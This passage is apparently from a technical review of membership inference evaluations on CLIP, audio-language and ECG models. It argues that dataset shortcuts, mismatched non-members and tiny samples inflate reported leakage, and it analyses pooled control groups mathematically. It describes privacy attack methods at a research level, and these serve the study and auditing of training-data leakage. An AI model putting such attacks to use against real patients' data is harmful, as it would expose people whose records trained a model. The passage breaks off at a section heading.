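The dropout method is a standard way to detect unfamiliar kinds of data. It switches off random parts of the network, repeats this 50 times and averages the similarity. Gomez included it to test whether a method could score well on the pooled evaluation by recognising datasets, and it scored higher than every published membership inference attack on that evaluation.

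Gomez's own loss-and-gradient attack needs access to the model's weights. The gradient measures how strongly further training would change a pair's embeddings, which should be less for pairs the model has already trained on. Gomez reports that this was the only attack significantly better than guessing on the matched test. But its 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.006 either side of 0.535. If the other intervals are about as narrow, the dropout method's 0.526 is also above chance, and the two similarity attacks may be as well. Several methods may therefore be detecting a little real leakage, but far less than the pooled evaluation suggested.

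Gomez changed the model and the members as well as the non-members, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But the two models had the same design, were trained on about the same amount of data, and averaged 56.2% and 56.3% accuracy on 38 other tasks. It would be surprising if one had memorised its training data and the other had memorised almost nothing.

### Audio models and a test with no non-members

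In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) audited Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo, two models that take in sound and produce text and whose training data is well documented. The attack feeds a recording to the model and computes 30 statistics of the model's confidence in its output. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, turns these statistics into a membership score.

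In one experiment, Dong and colleagues replaced the non-members with members of a different dataset, so that every recording in the test had been in the training data. The two groups no longer differed in membership, but the attack still separated them with an AUC as high as 1.0. One pair that reached 1.0 was SPGISpeech (financial speech) and Clotho (captioned everyday sounds).

When Dong and colleagues compared each dataset's training recordings with its own test recordings, the attack on Audio Flamingo 3 had AUCs of only 0.519 and 0.524. Because these show so little sign of memorisation in either dataset, the attack's perfect separation of the two must have come from differences between them, not from the model memorising one much better than the other. This is strong evidence that membership scores can depend on which dataset a recording comes from, which was the least certain premise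 of the shortcut argument. It is also an extreme case, since financial speech sounds nothing like everyday noises and the attack trained a separate classifier on each pair of datasets.

Dong and colleagues then ran the attack in the usual way on eight datasets, with the official training recordings as members and the official test recordings as non-members. They built blind attacks from three kinds of features:

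- metadata, such as duration, file size and word count;
- the words in the text;
- acoustic features, such as pitch, energy and the spectrum of the sound.

On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the attack on Audio Flamingo 3 had an AUC of 0.938. The blind attack reached 0.998 with acoustic features and 1.000 with metadata. Taking members and non-members from the same dataset had not removed the differences between them, because an official test split isn't necessarily random. In GigaSpeech, for example, the training and test recordings follow different transcription standards.

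SPGISpeech and Clotho were the best-matched datasets, with blind AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Attacks on the two models had AUCs between 0.489 and 0.524 on these datasets, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that the models leak little about individual recordings. They may be right, but a model could memorise the audiobooks in LibriSpeech without memorising the financial speech in SPGISpeech, and only a random split of LibriSpeech would rule that out.

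### Whether the attacks used the shortcut

A blind attack can find a shortcut that the attack on the model uses little, if at all. On TED-LIUM, another of the speech datasets, acoustic features separated the training and test recordings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.987, but the attack on Audio Flamingo 3 reached only 0.700.

Dong and colleagues therefore also measure the correlation between the blind attack's scores and those of the attack on the model. If the same recordings score high on both, the two attacks may be detecting the same cue. On LibriSpeech the correlation was 0.78, which the researchers treat as confirmation that the shortcut explains much of the success of the attack on the model.

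That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two accurate guesses about the same thing will agree with each other even if they rely on completely different clues. If the scores are related only through membership, their correlation is the product of each score's correlation with membership. For normally distributed scores with equal spread and equal numbers of members and non-members, a score's correlation with membership is

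r = d/√(d² + 4), where d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The real scores are not exactly normal, so the expected correlations below are rough. They are for Audio Flamingo 3 and the acoustic features.

| Dataset | AUC, attack on the model | AUC, blind attack | Correlation expected from membership alone | Correlation observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.938 | 0.998 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
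| GigaSpeech | 0.876 | 0.789 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| TED-LIUM | 0.700 | 0.987 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 | 0.667 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The LibriSpeech correlation is only a little higher than expected. The GigaSpeech correlation is lower but is better evidence of a shared cue, because it is well above the expected value (0.52 against 0.31). An auditor could calculate the correlation among members only, so that differences in membership cannot produce it.

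A correlation with metadata also means little unless a blind attack succeeds. On SPGISpeech, the metadata score had a correlation of 0.35 with the attack's score but barely separated members from non-members (an AUC of 0.516). The attack's score apparently varied with something like recording length, which didn't help identify members.

The VoxPopuli results are the hardest to explain by a shortcut. The attacks on the two models had AUCs of 0.620 and 0.681, and the acoustic blind attack did about as well. But its correlations with them were only 0.07 and 0.08, about what two unrelated clues would produce. The attacks may have detected real memorisation, or they may have used a shortcut that the acoustic features don't capture.

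Dong and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised particular voices saying particular words, because the AUCs fell to 0.484 and 0.498 when they had a speech synthesiser read the same words in a different voice. However, replacing the audio also removes any difference in recording conditions between the training and test recordings, so the AUC would fall whether the attacks had detected memorisation or that difference.

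Changing only one of the groups, as Even and colleagues did with press statement titles, is more informative. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) builds this comparison into a benchmark for language models. In one version, the members match the non-members in text quality, date range and vocabulary. The other version uses the same non-members but picks the members at random, matching only the amount of text.

### Real leakage from small training sets

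The near-chance results on matched data come mostly from models with enormous training sets. Gomez also trained CLIP models on smaller parts of CommonPool, with the same design, batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and ran the similarity attack on the matched test:

| Training pairs | AUC of the similarity attack |
|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.941 |
| 40 million | 0.625 |
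| 400 million | 0.511 |

The non-members came from the same shuffled collection as the members, so a dataset shortcut cannot explain the 0.941. Dubiński and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 633 Pokémon images and kept 200 others as non-members. Their best attack identified 99.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and even a simple loss attack identified 80.9%. They rightly present this as a misleading way to evaluate attacks on the original model. But the fine-tuned model did leak, and anyone with private images in such a small training set would have reason to worry.

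Gomez offers a theoretical explanation. Let the gap be the average similarity score of members minus that of non-members. The claim is that

gap ≤ 2ηTL/(τN),

where N is the number of training pairs, T is the number of passes through them, η is the size of each training step, τ is a constant in CLIP's loss and L limits how fast the similarity can change as the model's parameters change. Gomez assumes that all embeddings have length 1, that such an L exists, and that the model makes one update per pass using the whole dataset. Each pair then contributes 1/N of each update, and there are T updates, so a pair's total influence is proportional to T/N. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the AUC is Φ(gap/(√2σ)), which approaches 0.5 as the gap shrinks.

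The measurements fit the first part of this well. The gap fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/N across the three models. The derivation has several problems, though:

- The proof works out how much one pair changes the parameters and then treats this as the total change during training. The other pairs change them too, and that also raises the similarity scores of non-members.
- Real training uses small batches, here of 8,192 pairs. Each pair makes up 1/8,192 of one update per pass, however large the dataset is, so its direct contribution doesn't shrink as N grows. Something else would have to explain the trend. Later updates from other pairs might overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones, for example.
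- The AUC formula doesn't fit the smallest model. An AUC of 0.625 at 40 million pairs and a gap ten times as large at 4 million would give an AUC of 0.999, not 0.941, unless the scores were also about twice as spread out.

The bound also covers only attacks that use the overall similarity between an image and its caption. Gomez notes that it doesn't limit attacks that use gradients or look for a memorised face or rare word. It seems best to treat T/N as a description of three CLIP models, not as a formula for predicting leakage from other kinds of model. Still, as one would expect, leakage is greater when a model makes many passes over little data. Medical datasets are often far smaller than 4 million records, so the near-chance results for web-scale models are weak evidence that medical models are safe.

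The same trend counts against the original CLIP results. If memorisation had produced them, a model trained on less data should have been easier to attack. Ko and colleagues also attacked a model of the same design trained on the 12 million pairs of CC12M, and the similarity attack did worse, with an AUC of 0.696 against 0.746 for the LAION model. They suggest that the CC12M models may have overfitted more, but overfitting normally makes members easier to find. The two tests used different non-members, because LAION had to replace CC12M in the pool. If the attack was mainly detecting differences between datasets, that change alone could explain the lower score.

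## An audit of ECG encoders that used non-members from other datasets

Wang and colleagues trained ECG encoders on the recordings of as few as seven people, so memorisation is much more plausible than in a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs. They also took every non-member from a different dataset, so a dataset shortcut is plausible too. Some of their attacks separated members from non-members perfectly, but the published results do not show which explanation is right.

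### Five datasets and twenty encoders

The datasets come from PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings. Wang and colleagues list how many windows they extracted from each dataset but not how many people it contains, which matters more for an attack on people. The databases' own descriptions fill the gap:

- BUTQDB: Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues (2020), in *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)*, describe recordings of 15 people going about their daily lives.
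- CHFDB: PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database* covers 15 patients with severe heart failure.
- LTDB: PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Long-Term ECG Database* (1999) has seven recordings, presumably of seven people.
- MITDB: PhysioNet's introduction to the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database describes 48 recordings of 47 patients, about half of them chosen because they contain rare rhythms.
- SHAREE: Melillo, Izzo and colleagues, in *Smart Health for Assessing the Risk of Events via ECG (SHAREE database)*, describe 139 people with high blood pressure.

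| Dataset | People | Equipment | Samples per second | Length of a recording | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 15 | Bittium Faros 180, one lead | 1,000 | At least 24 hours | 344,660 |
| CHFDB | 15 | Portable recorders that kept about 0.1 to 40 Hz | 250 | About 20 hours | 215,177 |
| LTDB | 7 | Not given | 250 in the audit, probably 128 | 14 to 22 hours | 106,157 |
| MITDB | 47 | Nine Del Mar Avionics tape recorders | 360 | 30 minutes | 20,017 |
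| SHAREE | 139 | Portable recorders, 8-bit values | 128 | About 24 hours | 2,296,925 |

It isn't entirely clear which dataset "LTDB" is. Wang and colleagues describe recordings of 21 to 24 hours with annotated episodes of poor blood supply to the heart, which matches a different collection, the University of Ljubljana's *The Long-Term ST Database (LTST DB)*. But that collection's 86 recordings of 80 people would give at least 1.3 million windows, and the 106,157 in the audit fit the seven recordings of LTDB. The stated sampling rate of 250 samples a second may also be wrong. The header of an LTDB segment in PhysioNet's *QT Database* suggests an original rate of 128.

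Wang and colleagues put all five datasets through the shared preprocessing described earlier. (They give the length of a ten-second window as 2,000 samples, though at 250 samples a second it would be 2,500.)

They then trained four kinds of encoder, none of which needs labels:

- SimCLR-CNN applies standard contrastive training to a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the signal.
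- TS2Vec is also contrastive, but it compares the altered copies at several time scales, to capture both the shape of a beat and slower changes in rhythm.
- MAE-CNN is a masked autoencoder built from a convolutional network.
- MAE-Transformer is a masked autoencoder that uses the transformer design familiar from language models.

Both autoencoders learned to fill in the blanked-out half of the signal in each window. Wang and colleagues trained each kind of encoder separately on each dataset for 30 passes through the data, giving 20 encoders in total.

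### The three attacks

The attacks differ in how much the attacker can see:

- Score-only attack. The attacker gets one number per window, the reconstruction score for masked autoencoders or the similarity score for contrastive encoders, and averages each person's 50 highest.
- Learned attack. The attacker also knows some members and non-members, and trains a small neural network on four summaries of each person's window scores.
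- Embedding attack. The attacker gets the embeddings themselves and measures each person's distance to the five nearest known members.

Access to embeddings is a realistic assumption. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) note in *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model* that ECG models increasingly run as cloud services that return embeddings. They found that an attacker can use these embeddings to reconstruct the original ECG.

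For each attack, Wang and colleagues chose a threshold on one group of people, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate, and tested it on another group.

### Two accounts of the non-members

Wang and colleagues were modelling developers who train on nearly everyone in a dataset, so they drew non-members from a pool of the other four datasets. They aimed for as many non-members as members.

SHAREE may have dominated the pool of non-members for the other datasets' encoders, because it has more people than the other four datasets together. If everyone in the pool was equally likely to be picked, SHAREE supplied about two-thirds of the non-members for the BUTQDB and CHFDB encoders and 79% for the MITDB encoders. SHAREE's own encoders had 139 members, but the other datasets contain only 84 people, so the audit could not have used equal numbers of members and non-members without leaving some members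 out.

Wang and colleagues give two accounts of what the pool does. They write that it "removes trivial dataset-specific cues" when describing their experiments, but that it "may conflate subject-level participation signals with dataset- or institution-specific characteristics" when describing their threat model. They repeat this warning in their discussion of limitations and conclude that a successful attack does not necessarily identify individuals.

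The second account is right. Taking non-members from several datasets stops an attack from relying on the peculiarities of one comparison dataset, but the members still all come from one dataset and share its peculiarities. For example, only MITDB has half-hour recordings, so an attacker with the original recordings could identify every MITDB member by length, without querying the encoder.

Wang and colleagues defend the design anyway, on the grounds that revealing which institution a person's data came from is itself a privacy risk.

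### Results

The table gives the AUC of each attack, in the order score-only / learned / embedding.

| Dataset | SimCLR-CNN | TS2Vec | MAE-CNN | MAE-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 0.912 / 0.931 / 1.000 | 0.778 / 0.639 / 1.000 | 0.944 / 0.722 / 0.750 | 0.556 / 0.528 / 0.610 |
| CHFDB | 0.580 / 0.620 / 1.000 | 0.600 / 0.560 / 1.000 | 0.760 / 0.800 / 0.710 | 0.720 / 0.734 / 0.550 |
| LTDB | 0.594 / 0.594 / 0.750 | 0.556 / 0.522 / 0.680 | 0.533 / 0.596 / 0.520 | 0.574 / 0.556 / 0.510 |
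| MITDB | 0.639 / 0.585 / 0.680 | 0.647 / 0.594 / 0.660 | 0.563 / 0.592 / 0.550 | 0.606 / 0.591 / 0.540 |
| SHAREE | 0.637 / 0.647 / 0.690 | 0.556 / 0.627 / 0.680 | 0.490 / 0.667 / 0.580 | 0.599 / 0.588 / 0.520 |

The embedding attack was perfect against both contrastive encoders on BUTQDB and CHFDB, with a true-positive rate of 100% in all four cases. It did worse against the masked autoencoders, which mostly leaked more through their reconstruction error than through their embeddings.

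The learned attack was no better overall than the score-only attack. Its AUC was higher for nine encoders, lower for ten and the same for one. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning helps when signs of membership are spread over several summaries, and hurts when one score already captures them. With so few people, many of these differences could also be due to chance.

Their main conclusion is that leakage is worst in small datasets from a single institution and weaker in larger, more varied ones. They didn't report a blind attack, an encoder with random weights or a comparison with held-out people from the same dataset, so a dataset shortcut could explain much of this pattern too.

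### The nearest-neighbour attack as a dataset classifier

The perfect AUCs are the least convincing evidence of memorisation. The embedding attack measures how much a person resembles the rest of the training dataset, so it will succeed if the encoder places recordings from different datasets in different regions of the embedding space.

Many ECG encoders separate datasets in this way. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares six pretrained ECG models on recordings from four datasets, none of which Wang and colleagues used. On average, 71% to 100% of a recording's ten nearest neighbours came from its own dataset, depending on the model and the heart condition. With equal-sized datasets, chance would give 25% to 33%. For ECG-JEPA, the figure was 100% for both conditions, so a nearest-neighbour rule applied to its embeddings would identify a recording's dataset almost perfectly. However, some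 of the models had trained on some of these datasets, which may have made the datasets easier to separate.

Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) found a similar separation in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*. They trained a contrastive encoder on more than five million ECGs from four groups of patients in the United States, Brazil and China. Despite standardised preprocessing, the embeddings clustered by group, and the clusters seemed to reflect the recording device more than the patients. The separation was large enough that a network trained to predict age from the embeddings of Boston patients was wrong by an average of 24 years when applied to Brazilian ones.

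But the same study contains evidence against a shortcut in Wang and colleagues' encoders, each of which was trained on a single dataset. When Khattak and colleagues trained an encoder only on the Boston patients, embeddings from different groups overlapped much more.

There is good reason to expect this, because contrastive training pushes apart the embeddings of different recordings in a batch. Recognising the device is an easy way to tell recordings apart when a batch mixes devices, but it doesn't help when they all come from the same kind of device. Khattak and colleagues tested this by training another encoder on all four groups while filling each batch from only one of them. The clusters disappeared, and the average age error for the Brazilian patients fell to 7.9 years.

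This makes a device shortcut less likely in the ECG audit, but it doesn't rule one out:

- Khattak and colleagues judged the clustering from two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences that a distance calculation would detect.
- Their Boston encoder learned from 127,041 patients. An encoder trained on 15 people has seen far less variety and may respond in unexpected ways to anything unfamiliar.
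- An encoder can respond to a device without having learned to recognise it. The CHFDB recorders captured little above 40 Hz, for example, so a filter that responds to higher frequencies would give lower values on CHFDB even if its weights were random.

An encoder with random weights would have been an easy way to test the last possibility. If the embedding attack still had an AUC near 1.000 on that encoder, training could not be the reason.

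### Memorisation in small cohorts

Memorisation is a serious alternative explanation. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise heavily. Each person in BUTQDB or CHFDB supplied about 7% of the training data, compared with 0.7% in SHAREE, and training made 30 passes over the data. The number of passes probably matters, because Liu, Jia and colleagues found that stopping the training of image encoders early made membership harder to infer, though it also made the encoders somewhat less useful.

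This explanation partly fits the differences between datasets. The contrastive encoders trained on 15 people had embedding AUCs of 1.000, and those trained on MITDB and SHAREE had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69. A device shortcut might be expected to work on MITDB too, because its tapes left distinctive traces. PhysioNet reports that most of the mains interference in MITDB arose during tape playback, and that it appears at 30 Hz instead of the usual 60 Hz in recordings played at double speed.

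LTDB fits the memorisation explanation less well. With only seven people, it should have had the most memorisation, but the embedding AUCs for its contrastive encoders were 0.750 and 0.680. A dataset shortcut could explain this if LTDB was originally recorded at 128 samples a second, the same rate as SHAREE, which probably supplied most of LTDB's non-members. The attack would then have had one less difference between members and non-members to detect. But with so few people, the LTDB results are weak evidence for either explanation.

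A dataset shortcut would also produce a decline in larger datasets. More people means more varied embeddings, so the embedding of someone from another dataset is more likely to be close to a known member's by chance.

In the score-only attack on BUTQDB, the two masked autoencoders had very different AUCs: 0.944 for MAE-CNN and 0.556 for MAE-Transformer. If BUTQDB recordings were just easier to reconstruct than the others, both AUCs should have been high. The convolutional network therefore probably learned something about BUTQDB that the transformer didn't, but this could be either the heartbeats of 15 people or the noise of the Faros recorder. Attacking copies of the network saved after different numbers of training passes wouldn't show which it was, because adaptation to the recorder also grows with training.

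### Scores near chance

For SHAREE, the score-only attack on the MAE-CNN encoder had an AUC of 0.490, which is about chance. The SHAREE recordings all share a combination of sampling rate, resolution and patient group that no non-member has, but the attack still couldn't tell them from non-members. A difference in dataset is therefore not enough for every attack to succeed, which counts against the broadest version of the shortcut argument.

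The encoder may still have memorised some people, because a negative shift can hide memorisation. SHAREE's 8-bit values may cause such a shift. Coarse rounding adds small errors that a model can't predict, so SHAREE recordings may be harder to reconstruct than the others. The learned attack on the same encoder had an AUC of 0.667, which suggests that the two groups' scores differed. That attack trains on labelled examples, so it can use a difference in either direction.

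MITDB's short recordings cause a negative shift in the score-only attack, because averaging a person's top 50 window scores favours longer recordings. Each MITDB recording has only about 400 windows, compared with the 2,000 sampled from a day-long recording. If everyone's window scores followed the same normal distribution, the top 50 would average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean out of 2,000 windows, but only 1.6 out of 400. MITDB members would therefore score about 0.7 standard deviations lower than the non-members for a reason unrelated to the encoder.

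The score-only AUCs for MITDB were still between 0.563 and 0.647, and they might have been higher if the recordings had been of equal length. In the SHAREE evaluation, the bias raises the AUCs instead, because 47 of the 84 available non-members come from MITDB.

### A 1% false-positive rate with too few people

Wang and colleagues emphasise the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, but their datasets are too small to measure it.

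Suppose an auditor has m non-members for choosing the threshold. If m is less than 100, even one false positive is a rate above 1%, so the threshold has to be above the highest non-member score. A new non-member from the same pool is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that they score above all the others is

expected false-positive rate = 1/(m + 1).

This is 1% when m is 99, but 11% when m is 8. Checking the rate afterwards takes even more people. An auditor would need to test 299 non-members with no false positives to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, and the five datasets together contain only 223 people.

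Wang and colleagues don't report the sizes of their test groups, but these can be inferred from the embedding attack's true-positive rates. The rates are all multiples of 1/7 on BUTQDB and CHFDB, 1/3 on LTDB, 1/23 on MITDB and 1/69 on SHAREE. Each denominator is half the number of people in the dataset, rounded down, so Wang and colleagues appear to have counted everyone in each dataset as a member and tested half of them.

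The next table shows what can be measured with groups of this size, assuming that half of the available non-members were used to choose the threshold and the rest for testing. The last column gives the range that would contain about 95% of AUCs if the attack were guessing.

| Dataset | Members tested | Non-members tested | Expected false-positive rate at the "1%" threshold | AUCs consistent with guessing |
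|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 7 | 7 | 11% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| CHFDB | 7 | 7 | 11% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| LTDB | 3 | 3 | 20% | 0 to 1 |
| MITDB | 23 | 23 | 4% | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| SHAREE | 69 | 42 | 2% | 0.39 to 0.61 |

By this standard, none of the embedding AUCs for the masked autoencoders is clearly better than guessing, but the perfect AUCs are. If seven members and seven non-members were ranked at random, the chance of every member ranking above every non-member would be 1 in 3,432. Small samples therefore can't explain the perfect results, but those results don't show whether the attack detected memorisation or differences between the datasets.

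The true-positive rates are just as uncertain. MAE-CNN's rate of 0.429 on CHFDB means the attack identified three of seven members, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 82%.

Wang and colleagues also report attacker advantage. Every non-zero value is exactly 0.010 below the true-positive rate, so they seem to have subtracted the target false-positive rate of 1% rather than the observed rate. For example, the attack on MAE-Transformer for CHFDB correctly identified one of seven members, for a reported advantage of 0.133. If it also wrongly flagged one of seven non-members, the real advantage was zero.

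Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with the method as described:

- The embedding attack on LTDB needs five known members to measure distances to, and the true-positive rates imply at least three more for testing. LTDB has only seven recordings.
- In the learned attack on BUTQDB, the true-positive rates for the four encoders are 5/6, 3/8, 1/3 and 1/5. No single group of 15 or fewer members could produce all of these, so the test group must have changed from one encoder to another, or some of the figures are wrong.
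- Wang and colleagues identify people in BUTQDB by the part of the file name before the underscore. Nemcova and colleagues put the person's number in only the first three of the six digits there, and the other three number the recording. The rule would therefore count one woman as two people and one man as three. The multiples of 1/7 fit 15 people better than 18, so the actual code may have done something else. If it did follow the rule, the embedding attack could have matched some test members to their own other recordings.

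### Whether people could have been held out

Wang and colleagues trained all 20 encoders themselves, so they could have left a random half of SHAREE's 139 people out of training and used them as non-members. An outside auditor of a finished model may have no non-members from the same source.

Wang and colleagues say they used non-members from other datasets to model real deployments, in which developers use almost everyone in a cohort. This is a reasonable description of what developers do, and it explains why an auditor might have to use other datasets, but it doesn't justify avoiding a better comparison when one is available. They could have run both evaluations, using the cross-dataset one to model an outside attacker and held-out people to find out how much of the attack's success came from memorisation. For future work they suggest data from several sites with aligned preprocessing,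 which would reduce the differences between datasets but might not remove them.

Holding people out of training has two drawbacks. An encoder trained on seven people from BUTQDB might memorise more than one trained on all 15, so results from the first wouldn't apply exactly to the second. A single split would also leave only eight non-members, too few to measure a low false-positive rate.

Repeating the split would help with the second problem. If Wang and colleagues trained 20 encoders of one kind, each on a different random half of BUTQDB, each person would be a member for about ten of them and a non-member for the rest. They could then compare each person's scores with and without that person's recordings in training, as Knolle and colleagues did. If the computation needed for training is proportional to the number of windows, this would take less than a third of the computation used for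 the original 20 encoders, because BUTQDB is much smaller than SHAREE.

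## What pooling several datasets can and cannot remove

An auditor who has no held-out people from the training dataset must take non-members from one or more other datasets. A mixed-source control group pools these cross-dataset non-members from several datasets. It is usually better than a single dataset picked at random, but it does not remove the main problem, the dataset shortcut.

### The case for pooling

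With only one comparison dataset, an attack can succeed by recognising that dataset's peculiarities. If every non-member's recording has a strong 50 Hz hum, anyone without the hum looks like a member. If the non-members come equally from four datasets and only one has the hum, the hum identifies only a quarter of them, and the attack needs other cues to identify the rest.

Differences in difficulty may also average out. If some datasets are harder for the model than its training dataset and others are easier, the pool's average score could be close to that of people held out of training. Pooling also provides more people, which helps when some datasets have only seven or 15.

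However, pooling doesn't remove the peculiarities of the training dataset, which every member shares, as in the audit by Wang and colleagues.

The averaging argument works only if some of the other datasets are easier for the model than the training dataset. But a model adapts to the data it trains on, which tends to make every other dataset harder. When that happens, all four scores are too low, and so is their average.

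### The best possible blind attack

Some simple mathematics shows how much pooling can help. Let P be the distribution of records among members and Q the distribution in the pool. A blind attack amounts to a set A of records that it labels as members. Its true-positive rate is P(A), its false-positive rate is Q(A), and its advantage is the difference. The largest advantage that any blind attack can have is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

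TV(P, Q) = max over A of [P(A) − Q(A)].

The best choice of A contains every record that is more common among members than in the pool. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

*Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) uses the same identity to compare the models that training produces with and without a particular record, so the distance measures how much a model can reveal about that record. Here the distance is between the records themselves and measures how much a dataset shortcut could achieve.

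It is a standard property of total variation distance that applying the same function to both distributions cannot increase it. If a model has memorised none of its training records, its membership score is just a function of the record, so no attack on that model can have a greater advantage than the best blind attack. TV(P, Q) is therefore the largest advantage that shortcuts alone can give.

Auditors can't observe this ceiling. Blind attacks like those of Das and colleagues show only that the distance is at least as large as the attacks' advantage.

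Now suppose that source k makes up a share w_k of the pool and has distribution Q_k. For any set A,

P(A) − Q(A) = Σ w_k [P(A) − Q_k(A)].

None of the brackets can exceed TV(P, Q_k), so

TV(P, Q) ≤ Σ w_k TV(P, Q_k).

The best blind advantage against a pool is therefore at most the weighted average of the best advantages against its sources, so the case for pooling is partly correct. The advantage is often below that average because the attack must use the same set A against every source.

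But a pool can be worse than its best source. If one source is identical to the members and another has nothing in common with them, the distance is 0 for the first source and 0.5 for an equal pool of the two. An auditor who knows that one dataset closely resembles the training data should probably use that dataset alone.

The distance reaches zero only if P = Σ w_k Q_k, meaning the members are distributed exactly like a mixture of the other sources in the same proportions as the pool. Some theories of learning from several sources make a similar assumption. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017), for example, combines predictors from several sources into one for a new target, and assumes that the target is a mixture of those sources or close to one. There is little reason to expect a medical dataset with its own recorder and kind of patient to be such a mixture.

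### A pool that works

Suppose a hospital recorded half of the members on device X and half on device Y, while one comparison dataset used only device X and another used only device Y. The datasets differ in no other way.

When all the non-members come from the first dataset, the best blind attack labels every device Y recording as a member. It identifies half of the members with no false positives, so its advantage is 0.5. Using only the second dataset gives the same advantage, with the devices swapped. When the non-members are an equal pool of the two datasets, each device is as common among non-members as among members, and the best blind advantage is 0.

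The pool must also contain each device in the same proportion as the members do. If the device X dataset supplies 80% of the pool, labelling every device Y recording as a member correctly identifies 50% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.3. Drawing people at random from all the available datasets lets the largest one dominate, as SHAREE probably did in the ECG audit.

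Matching each characteristic separately also isn't enough. Suppose the members are split equally between outpatients, for whom the hospital used device X, and inpatients, for whom it used device Y. One comparison dataset has inpatients on X, and the other has outpatients on Y. Pooling the two equally gives the right shares of devices and patient types, but no one in the pool has the same combination of the two as any member, so the best blind advantage is 1.

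Devices and patient characteristics are correlated in real data. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) examined 8,888 ECGs from the two most common devices at a single site. Features from ECGFounder, a pretrained ECG model, distinguished the devices with an AUC of 0.959. The patients' age, sex and diagnosis alone predicted the device with an AUC of 0.750, and adding the year of the recording raised this to 0.839. *PhysioTRACE* therefore attributes the result to equipment, era and workflow together, rather than to hardware alone. Pooled non-members recorded on the same devices as the members, but in a different decade, might still not match them.

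ECGFounder was one of the two models in *Looking Beyond Accuracy* whose embeddings separated the datasets least. A model can apparently mix datasets fairly well in its embeddings and still retain a lot of information about how a recording was made.

### A pool that fails

Suppose that 95% of members carry some signature, such as the trace of a particular filter, and that at most 2% of the records in any other source do. An attack that labels every record with the signature as a member identifies 95% of members and wrongly flags at most 2% of the pooled non-members, however the sources are weighted. Its advantage is therefore at least 0.93 and its AUC at least 0.965.

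Adding more sources makes no difference unless a new source shares the member dataset's signature. If no other source has it, the evaluation also lacks overlap, which requires that every kind of record found among members could also be found among non-members.

The ECG audit is probably closer to this example than to the one with two devices, because its datasets differ so much in equipment and patients. Pooling also failed in the CLIP evaluation described earlier, where captions alone separated members from a pool of three datasets with an AUC of 0.984.

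A weaker signature can also distinguish members from the pool if each person contributes many records. Suppose a cue appears in 55% of members' windows and 45% of the pool's. The advantage from one window is only 0.10. With 100 independent windows per person, an attack that labels someone a member if more than 50 of their windows have the cue has an advantage of about 0.68. *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage* (2024) gives a general theorem for the best advantage from any number of samples. Real windows from the same person resemble one another, so the advantage would grow more slowly. Still, an auditor checking whether a pool matches the members should compare people using all their windows together, rather than comparing single windows.

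### False-positive rates source by source

A pooled false-positive rate is an average over the sources, so a rate of 1% over four equal sources could mean 1% in each, or 4% in one and 0% in the others. A source that makes up a share w of the pool can have a rate as high as 1%/w.

The pooled false-positive rate can be low even when the rate for a small source is high. The full pool for the MITDB encoders in the ECG audit would contain 176 people, including seven from LTDB. If an attack wrongly flagged one of those seven and nobody else, the pooled rate would be 0.6%, but the rate for LTDB would be 14%.

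The rate for same-source non-members can be higher than the rate for any source in the pool. To see this, take the earlier worked example, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, and replace the single comparison group with four equal sources:

| Group | Mean score | Share flagged at a threshold of 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 2.2 | 45% |
| Same-source non-members | 2.0 | 37% |
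| Source A, B or C | −2.0 | Almost 0% |
| Source D | 0.58 | 4% |
| Pool of A, B, C and D | | 1% |

Reporting results for each source, rather than only for the pool, would reveal the 4% but give no indication of the 37%, which is the rate that matters for the hospital's other patients.

AUCs average in the same way. The AUC against a pool is the average of the AUCs against its parts, weighted by their sizes. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) has a good example, from an attack on Stable Diffusion that used the LAION-MI evaluation set. Members' images fitted their captions better than non-members' did, and this alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.668. The researchers therefore kept only a matched subset of the non-members, which brought that AUC down to 0.503. They then ran their attack against each group of non-members, using the same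 6,400 members throughout:

| Non-members | Number | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9,578 | 0.611 |
| Kept after matching | 6,400 | 0.571 |
| Excluded by matching | 3,178 | 0.691 |

The two groups of non-members could also be told apart, with an AUC of 0.635, which membership cannot explain. Even the 0.571 may partly reflect differences other than membership, since the matching was based only on how well images and captions fit together.

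Reporting results separately for each source is useful because every comparison uses the same members, so the memorisation term does not change. In the worked example, the members' average score is 4.2 higher than source A's but only 1.62 higher than source D's. The 2.58 difference between these two gaps must come from the sources.

Similar results for every source would be less informative. If all four sources had a mean score of 0, the AUC would be 0.94 against each, but 2.0 of the 2.2 gap in mean score would still be due to the shift between datasets, even though the consistency might make the finding look robust.

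### Leaving out one source at a time

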